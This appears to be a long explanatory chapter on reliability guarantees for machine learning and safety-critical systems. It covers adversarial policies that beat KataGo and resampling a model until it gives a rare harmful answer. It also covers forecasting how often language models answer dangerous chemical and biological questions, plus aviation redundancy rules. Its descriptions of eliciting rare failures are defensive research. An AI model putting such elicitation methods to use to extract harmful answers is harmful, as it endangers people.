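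An opponent, by contrast, looks for the region because the system fails there. If an opponent can produce inputs from the region at will, their rarity in the test data hardly matters, because the opponent chooses how often they occur in use, up to 100% of the time.

People can also seek out errors without meaning to. Suppose an improved app calls a death cap edible in only 1% of photographs. A forager who doesn't like the answer keeps taking photographs from different angles until the app calls the mushroom edible. If the errors are independent, twenty photographs give about an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer, and the forager will act on that one.

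### Weak opponents against superhuman Go programs

Researchers have studied deliberate attacks in detail in the board game Go, where players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position. Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

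The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured it.

KataGo plays better if it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players, but the second attacker beat it in 95.7% of games. Even at 10 million positions, the attacker won 72%.

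Both attackers lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo, only by steering the game into positions it badly misjudges. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Such rings are presumably very rare when KataGo plays itself, so mistakes in them hardly affected its average results. A guarantee based on ordinary games could have correctly given KataGo a very low error rate.

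KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained that attacker against the new version in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and the attacker's win rate rose to 92%. The retraining took only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

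Tseng and colleagues then tried a stronger defence of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had already played, but it did much worse against new ones.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
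|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the attacker of the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

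As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks still beat it. The first two defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo looked further ahead. But a human beginner can learn to avoid every kind of ring from a short explanation, while KataGo seems to have learned each kind separately. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

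### Whether to demand protection against the worst case

Mangal and colleagues argue that worst-case demands are too strong when nobody is attacking the system. Local and global robustness treat all nearby inputs alike, even those that almost never occur in the real world. If an input is unlikely enough, they say, a failure on it may be acceptable in practice. Marzari and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize strict verification. A single changed pixel can make a whole set of inputs fail verification, so the result doesn't distinguish an isolated failure from a large and dangerous region. Bensalem and colleagues go further and consider it infeasible to guarantee that such systems will never fail, because their surroundings are too uncertain.

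These are good reasons not to chase every possible failure, but a rare input can be ignored only if the harm it could do is also limited. If a strange speck of dust makes the app mistake one edible mushroom for another, the mistake doesn't matter. Death caps are unlikely inputs too, but suppose the loss from calling one edible is a million units, compared with 1 unit for an ordinary error. An app that meets the guarantee but calls every death cap edible then has an expected loss of about 10 units per photograph, nearly all of it from death caps.

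*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, would consider the problem of deliberate attacks solved once nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

This suggests demanding worst-case protection only inside the critical region. To check that, a verifier needs a mathematical description of the region. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because the inputs are five numbers and "far away and much slower" is a range for some of them. But nobody can write a formula that covers all photographs of death caps and nothing else, so the app's developers would have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee about death caps.

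### Guarantees for the region itself

A guarantee for a region R has the same form as before, but it counts only the inputs in R:

P(err in R ≤ ε_R) > 1 − δ_R

The developers could test the app on death caps alone and report that error rate separately. They could also use conformal prediction to set a separate cutoff for the species. With 999 labelled photographs of death caps, they could choose a cutoff so that the app's lists omit the death cap for at most one death cap photograph in a thousand. Collecting 999 such photographs from users would require about 100 million submissions. Mushroom experts could take some instead, but their photographs may be sharper and better lit than those foragers take.

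In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) apply the idea to a program that detects people and vehicles in images from cars. They divide the images by weather and time of day, and keep a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each combination. The program found about 65% of the 24,650 people in the test images, and also about 65% of those in clear daylight. The images taken in fog at dawn or dusk contained only 22 people, and the program found 5 of them.

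Herd and colleagues put the detection rate in fog at 25%, slightly above the raw 5 in 22 because their method starts from a neutral assumption. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. The overall figure doesn't show how poorly the program performs in fog or how little evidence there is about it. In the most extreme case, the test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the program missed it. The raw detection rate is 0%, but Herd and colleagues estimate 33% with very high uncertainty, which seems a fairer account of a single observation.

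Developers have to choose the situations in advance, so this method can't reveal a problem in a region that nobody thought of. It also needs enough data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, give 1,024 combinations, which would leave an average of 24 people in each. The rate for each situation is still an average, so the rate for fog could be much better than the rate for children in grey coats in fog.

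The system also has to identify correctly which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Even a few wrong labels had a visible effect because there were so few real foggy cases.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a method that finds the regions automatically. It groups past inputs by how the network represents them internally and draws a box around each group. While the system is in use, a monitor accepts a decision if the input falls in a box where past decisions were good, and rejects it if the input falls in a box where they were bad. Each box has its own PAC guarantee, and a second guarantee limits how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs to a confirmed box. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two to future work. They also point out that warning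 about every input would make the system perfectly safe but of little use.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Developers can also keep a single overall guarantee but limit the expected loss instead of the error rate. With the costs above, a limit of 0.1 units per photograph would allow the app to be wrong on at most 1% of death caps, because 0.01 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 0.1. This method requires the developers to assign a finite cost to a poisoning and specify which errors carry it.

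Weighting doesn't make death caps easier to find in a random test. If the app is wrong about all of them, the true expected loss is at least 10, but most tests with 10,000 photographs would give an estimate close to zero, and a test that happened to contain one death cap would give an estimate of about 100.

Importance sampling deals with this. The developers could test 5,000 photographs of death caps and 5,000 of other mushrooms, then scale the results to the real frequencies. If the app got 50 of the death caps wrong, they would estimate a 1% error rate on death caps and a loss of 0.1 units per photograph from those errors. If death caps became more common, they could recalculate the loss. At one photograph in a hundred, the same error rate would give a loss of 100 units per photograph. To do this, they need a reliable way to get typical death cap photographs and a good estimate of how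 common death caps are.

### Bounds that hold under a limited shift

Some guarantees still hold when the input distribution changes, as long as it doesn't change too much. One version assumes that no input becomes more than K times as common as it was in testing. Each error can then become at most K times as common too, so

error rate in use ≤ K × ε

With ε = 0.001 and K = 10, the limit is 1%. With K = 1,000 it is 100%, which is useless.

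Another version limits the share of inputs that changes. If a share t of the probability moves from some inputs to others, the worst that can happen is that all of it moves to inputs where the system fails:

error rate in use ≤ ε + t

When death caps rise from one photograph in 100,000 to one in a hundred, t is just under 0.01, so the error rate is at most 1.1%. This is close to the actual rate of 1% if the app is wrong about every death cap. The bound is therefore accurate, but it still allows more than 10,000 poisonings in a million uses.

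A separate guarantee for death caps is much more useful here. If the app is wrong on at most 1% of death cap photographs, it will make at most one such error per 10,000 photographs after the thousandfold increase. Even if every photograph showed a death cap, the error rate would be no more than 1%. Both limits assume that the new photographs of death caps are similar to those in the test.

Developers can't tell from the test data how large a future shift will be. They have to estimate it from other information, such as where death caps grow and how many people there use the app, and keep checking the estimate while the app is in use. None of these limits would protect users from someone who wanted to poison them. That person could photograph death caps until the app called one edible, then send that photograph to everyone.

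## Whether a very low failure rate can be shown

A company can show that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses by running it a few thousand times and counting the failures. For a target like aviation's 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same approach would take hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers and statisticians have found ways to test less, but each replaces some of the tests with an assumption.

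### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its chance of failing each test is p, a run that clean has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence rule out every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3 and

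p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a system passes *n* tests without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions when it has to act) without failing, which supports a rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If the system fails once during the test, the 3 in the 95% rule becomes 4.7, so the same claim needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000.

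Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running side by side would need 340 years. The world's commercial jets, which flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 by Boeing's count, would need 38 years if every jet carried the equipment. Running units side by side works only if failures don't depend on how long a unit has been on. If a fault appears only after 200 days of continuous running, a thousand units that each run for 100 days will never show it.

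The test inputs also have to resemble those in real use, and the checker has to notice every failure. If the checker overlooks half of all failures at random, n clean tests support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 6/n. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the checker always overlooks.

### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test computers that control aircraft. Their target was a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just meets this target fails once in ten billion hours on average, so testers with one unit would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 100 units they would wait 11,400 years, and with 10,000 units 114 years. Butler and Finelli add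 that testers can rarely afford more than ten units, and that a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Testing takes so long partly because a flight-control computer handles so many inputs. At ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so its chance of failing on any one of them has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the same target would take 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli doubt that a lower input rate helps much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work on each input, and someone still has to check every answer.

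The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor is a more favourable case, because it rarely has to act. Bishop and colleagues describe the example of Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the 1990s. The original requirement was that the shutdown software fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler backup without software. After the reactor was licensed, testers ran the software on a large number of realistic demands, and the results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. Showing the original figure at 99% confidence would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure.

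### Why repairing faults doesn't avoid the wait

Developers normally repair a program each time it fails in testing, so it should fail less often over time. *Reliability-growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider these models trustworthy in many cases, but only for modest reliability targets.

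In tests of a command-and-control system, a reliability model predicted an average wait of 289 units of running time until the next failure, after 40 failures in 6,380 units. After 130 failures in 74,364 units, it predicted 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the predicted wait had grown less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures usually appear first. Once developers repair those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

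Butler and Finelli extrapolated one of these trends. An experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If each repair kept cutting the failure rate by the same factor, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond what the experiment measured.

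A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse this might make the program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only way to gain confidence in the last repair seems to be a long run without failures, the test developers wanted to avoid.

### What a clean record supports

Bayesian statistics takes into account what people knew about the system before the test, which the rule of three leaves out. An observer starts with a belief about how likely each failure rate is, then revises it in proportion to how probable the test results would be at that rate.

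Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who starts with no useful knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000, and about a one in a million chance of another billion. The observer needs to see a billion clean hours before there is an even chance of a billion more. The same starting belief gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the rule of three still holds.

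An observer with a stronger starting belief needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In another example from Littlewood and Strigini, a customer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will allow only a thousand hours of tests. A test with no failures will satisfy the customer only if they already believed the chance was almost even.

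Such a belief might come from the developer's record. If a company's methods have succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about them, the chance that they succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is still 1 in 12. A project counts as a success only if its product reached the very low failure rate, which is as hard to establish for the earlier products as for the new one.

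### A low failure rate or no faults at all

People who build life-critical software seldom think of an extra check as a way to lower its failure rate, according to Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. They hope that it will leave the software with no dangerous faults. Bertolino and Strigini call software *perfect* if it has no such faults, and show how the two aims are related. Let q be the probability that a program is perfect, and θ the chance that it fails in one use if it isn't. Then

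chance of no failure in T uses = q + (1 − q) × (1 − θ)ᵀ

A perfect program never fails, however long people use it, so q doesn't shrink as T grows. The other term shrinks towards zero. The table gives the chance of a whole service life without failure when q is zero.

| System | Uses in its service life | θ = 10⁻³ | θ = 10⁻⁵ | θ = 10⁻⁷ | θ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 94% | 99.94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
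| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners for 30 years | 3.6 million flights | about 0 | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars for 10 years | 3 billion trips | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

Testers can get a useful answer for the reactor from a few thousand demands. For the airliner, a failure rate of one in a million flights would leave only a 3% chance that the whole fleet avoids a failure. But if there is also a 90% chance that the software is perfect, the fleet's chance of avoiding a failure is at least 90%. Moderate confidence in perfection therefore gives better assurance than a very low failure rate when people will use a system millions of times.

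The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a fixed limit, or for a particular kind of failure that a mathematical proof excludes. Even then, they would want to know how often similar programs had turned out to be free of faults and how often similar proofs had missed something. They found that developers weren't collecting these figures.

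A high probability that a program is perfect also doesn't show how bad the program is if it isn't perfect. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it. The Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a fault that stopped the Shuttle's computers from synchronising in more than one in a hundred start-ups. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend realistic testing even when it can't confirm the target.

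### Why aviation standards prescribe methods

The 10⁻⁹ target for airliners doesn't apply to faults in their software. According to the 1985 and 1992 versions of DO-178, the industry's guidance on airliner software, methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed to the level required" (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). The guidance therefore states no permitted error rate, and calls for developers to follow good practice and document their work.

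Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the software by a method that can't prove it either. Some people have since used their paper to defend the standard, arguing that if 10⁻⁹ can't be shown, DO-178 was right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) don't accept this defence in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They would rather state how much confidence the evidence supports, however little, and let society decide openly whether to accept the risk.

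Testing before an aircraft enters service can't show whether the prescribed methods achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or only 10⁻⁶. But the methods' defenders are right that a demand for proof of 10⁻⁹ would probably produce invented numbers. The best evidence would be a record of how well each method had worked on earlier projects. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that developers had made better tools for proving properties of programs, but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

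*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety equipment, highly recommends statistical tests for software at its strictest level, while acknowledging that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with other equipment.

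Computers have become much faster since 1993, so developers can now run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits on what testing can show, and they say they never set a fixed number beyond which no claim is possible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers catches every mistake.

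### Starting from one statement by an expert

A full Bayesian analysis requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can supply. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from Bishop and colleagues, requires only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails on at most one demand in 2,000". It then assumes the worst about everything the expert didn't specify.

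Write y for the claimed limit, here 0.0005, and x for the expert's doubt, here 0.01. Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails at exactly the rate y if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x

This comes to about 0.0105, or one in 95, nearly all of it from the doubt. By this formula, an expert who wanted to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000.

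Testing improves the result quickly. A single success shows that the system doesn't fail every time. As more tests succeed, the worst case becomes an intermediate failure rate, high enough to be dangerous but low enough for the system to have passed so far. After 50 demands without a failure, the limit falls from one in 95 to about one in 1,745. An observer with no starting knowledge would need over 1,700 failure-free demands to reach that limit. The expert's opinion replaces nearly all of those tests, so the result is no more reliable than the opinion.

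However many tests succeed, the limit never falls below the expert's one in 2,000, because the worst case puts the failure rate at exactly that figure. Bishop and colleagues avoid this by letting the expert also state a probability that the system has no faults. If that probability is 90%, their formula gives a limit of about one in 31,000 after a thousand demands without a failure, compared with about one in 2,000 otherwise. The method also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the limit, which applies to a single demand, to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, because that calculation has a different worst case.

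### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling, which the mushroom app's developers could use to test more death caps, can save far more tests when failures are rarer. Suppose a system fails on one input in 100 million. If testers make the inputs that cause failure a million times as common, they should see about 100 failures in 10,000 tests. Each counts as a millionth of a failure, which gives the right answer: 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁸. If P(x) is the normal probability of input x and Q(x) its probability in the test, the general formula is

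failure rate = average of e(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q

where e(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small language models, programs that predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. They fed the models random text of eight kinds, such as fragments of computer code or strings of Spanish words. The "failure" was that the model chose one particular word as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, they picked 256 words that the model chose on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary random sampling would almost always find nothing. (The true rates are rough at the low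 end, since a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.)

One version of importance sampling measured how much each word in the input pushed the model towards the target word, and made the helpful words more common. A more elaborate version started with one input and repeatedly changed one word, favouring changes that brought the model closer to the target. It could find words that worked only in combination. This version did better on the largest of the three models, and the simpler one did better on the smallest. Both gave better estimates than the other methods in the study.

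Importance sampling works only if the testers can find inputs that cause the failure. If two unrelated kinds of input cause it and the search finds only one, the estimate will nearly always be too low. If the search finds neither, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that estimates of zero often occur with the rarest target words. A developer who didn't know how hard the search was could easily take a zero as evidence that the failure rate is very low.

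The testers also need to know how likely each input is in normal use. Wu and Hilton knew this exactly because they had generated the text at random, one word at a time, but nobody knows the exact probability that a customer will type a particular question.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer on a few. An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a question's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. A hundred questions may all produce refusals in an ordinary test even though one question's elicitation probability is one in a thousand and another's is one in a trillion.

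Most of the danger comes from the few worst questions, and a larger group of users will ask worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, Q(n) follows a pattern from the statistics of extreme values:

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten worst questions in the test. Suppose, for example, that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 8 to 6, or to three quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, it will be 4.5 for one question in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 should then produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries.

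Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 questions for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst question among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions was too low in 72%. Some forecasts were much less accurate, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

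In most of these experiments, a "harmful answer" meant one exact sentence, and Jones and colleagues could calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each question and looked for a word that would reveal the recipe. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce such an answer more than half the time.

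The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test. A company that tests a thousand questions and expects a billion in use would have to extend the line a thousand times further, based on ten points. The method also assumes that the questions in the test and in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their questions in response to the model's answers. If an attacker finds a more effective kind of question, the line changes and the old forecast no longer applies.

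### Estimates from inside the network

Some rare failures may be impossible to find by search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length computed from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. Wu and Hilton hope that estimates based on a network's internal workings could likewise succeed where search fails.

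A town's flood risk roughly illustrates how such an estimate can work. Suppose the town floods only when a very high tide coincides with very heavy rain, which hasn't happened in a thousand days of records. An engineer could pair every day's tide with every day's rain, which gives a million combinations, and count how many would cause a flood. This works if tides and rain are independent. But if storms both raise the sea and bring rain, the engineer will underestimate the risk.

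Wu and Hilton's method uses a model's *activations*, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer. They record the activations just before the final step for 65,536 inputs and split each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that would make the model choose the target word. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple baseline that assumed a bell curve.

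Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, for example if they tend to take extreme values on the same inputs. Parulekar and Liu found that treating them as independent mainly made the estimates for rare words too high. Their own method avoids the pairing and approaches the rare event in stages. It fits a smooth distribution to the activations, draws many points from it and keeps those closest to producing the target word. It then makes small random changes to copies of these points, keeps the closest again, and repeats. If each stage keeps one point in ten, nine stages reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. The result is reliable only if the fitted distribution matches the real activations far out in the tail, where there is little data to check it.

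Which of the two methods is better depends on how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two errors about equally, their staged method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better, because its estimates usually erred high. A developer trying to rule out a catastrophe would probably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

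Both studies used very small models and a single output word, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton say the behaviour people worry about involves long answers or actions in the outside world. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer who needed the estimate wouldn't have those rates.

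### When the argument itself may be wrong

Anyone who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ without three billion hours of tests relies on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg divide the risk accordingly:

total risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose an argument concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is 10⁻⁴. Then

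total risk = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This total is about a hundred times the claimed figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the engineers improved the calculation until it gave 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁷.

If nobody knows how likely the system is to fail when an assumption is false, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a more cautious calculation that treats failure as certain in that case. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false assumption, the total chance of failure is then about 1 in 1,000. This is a safe upper limit but usually far too pessimistic, since a system can work well even if its designers' argument for it was wrong.

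Extensive testing can also fail to expose a flawed argument. Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, in a system that fails only when at least two of them fail together. If their failures are independent, the system fails at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If some inputs are hard for all three, the true rate might be 10⁻⁷, over 300 times as high. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure in either case.

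The two extra numbers in the formula are hard to estimate. The record of similar systems gives some idea of the risk if the argument is flawed. The chance of a flaw is harder to estimate, because few industries record how often their safety arguments turn out to be wrong. But even rough values indicate where more work would help. In the example, the total risk would fall almost tenfold if a second team found nine out of ten flaws, or if the design limited the risk to 10⁻⁵ even when the argument was wrong.

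## Designing so that one error is not a catastrophe

Engineers who can't prove that a part will never fail can still design the system so that the part's failure does little harm. A passenger lift usually hangs from several steel ropes, any one of which could hold the loaded car. If all of them broke, brakes would clamp the car to its guide rails. Nobody would accept a falling car every few years, but the building's owner can accept a broken rope that often because the other ropes carry the load until a mechanic replaces it.

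How much error is tolerable in one component depends on the whole system. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from scientific advisers to the US government, designers often divide the risk allowed for the whole system among its components. A component's share can be larger if other parts of the system catch its errors.

### No catastrophe from a single failure

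Section 25.1709 of the US aviation rules, which covers aircraft wiring, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The FAA applies the same two requirements to an airliner's other systems. If the failure of one valve would bring the aircraft down, the design breaks the rule, even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve will fail only once in 100 billion flight hours, a hundred times better than the usual limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

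Designing an aircraft to fly without a particular valve is useful even if the valve is expected to fail very rarely, because the failure rate could be miscalculated. A bad batch of metal might make the valve fail a thousand times as often as the manufacturer expects. If the aircraft can fly without the valve, that mistake will lead to repairs instead of a crash.

US nuclear regulations treat a reactor's main safety systems similarly. The emergency cooling system, which pumps water into an overheating core, must work even if one of its components fails and the plant has lost its outside power supply.

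In a 2022 proposal, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of events that cannot be shown to be independent, such as failures with a common cause. Two sensors that freeze in the same cloud would count as one failure, and the manufacturer would have to show that this can't happen or that the aircraft can survive it.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that earlier rules allowed aircraft designs in which a hidden failure could combine with a second one to cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits the likelihood of such a catastrophe when either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight.

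Suppose a main pump and its backup each fail independently once in 100,000 hours. If mechanics test both before every one-hour flight, both will fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flights. If they test the backup only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 0.5% of the time. The main pump will then fail with no working backup about once in 20 million hours, 500 times as often.

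### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The single-failure rule applies only to conditions that the manufacturer's analysts class as catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, a false reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

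Boeing's analysts had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", partly because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition, so under that rating one sensor was enough. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours meets the limit for a major condition but fails ten thousand times too often for a catastrophic one.

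The pilots were the main safeguard against a false activation, but they weren't an independent one. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off other misleading cockpit warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

In the revised software, MCAS stays off if the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. A sensor can still fail, but one false reading should no longer be enough to cause a crash.

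### The arithmetic of redundancy

Some safety systems have two channels, such as two sensors with their own computers, and fail only if both channels fail. If each channel has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. Testing one part to that level would take far too long, but a few hundred thousand hours of testing are enough to support 10⁻⁵ for each channel.

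A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Write p for the chance that a channel fails, and β for the share of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other channel. Then, if β is small,

chance that both fail ≈ βp + p²

If β is 1%, the first term is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, which is a thousand times the second. The table gives results for other values of β. The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three channels.

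| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

When β is 1%, a third channel is almost useless. The designers would do better to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both channels. If they eliminate nine in ten of these causes, the joint failure rate falls almost tenfold.

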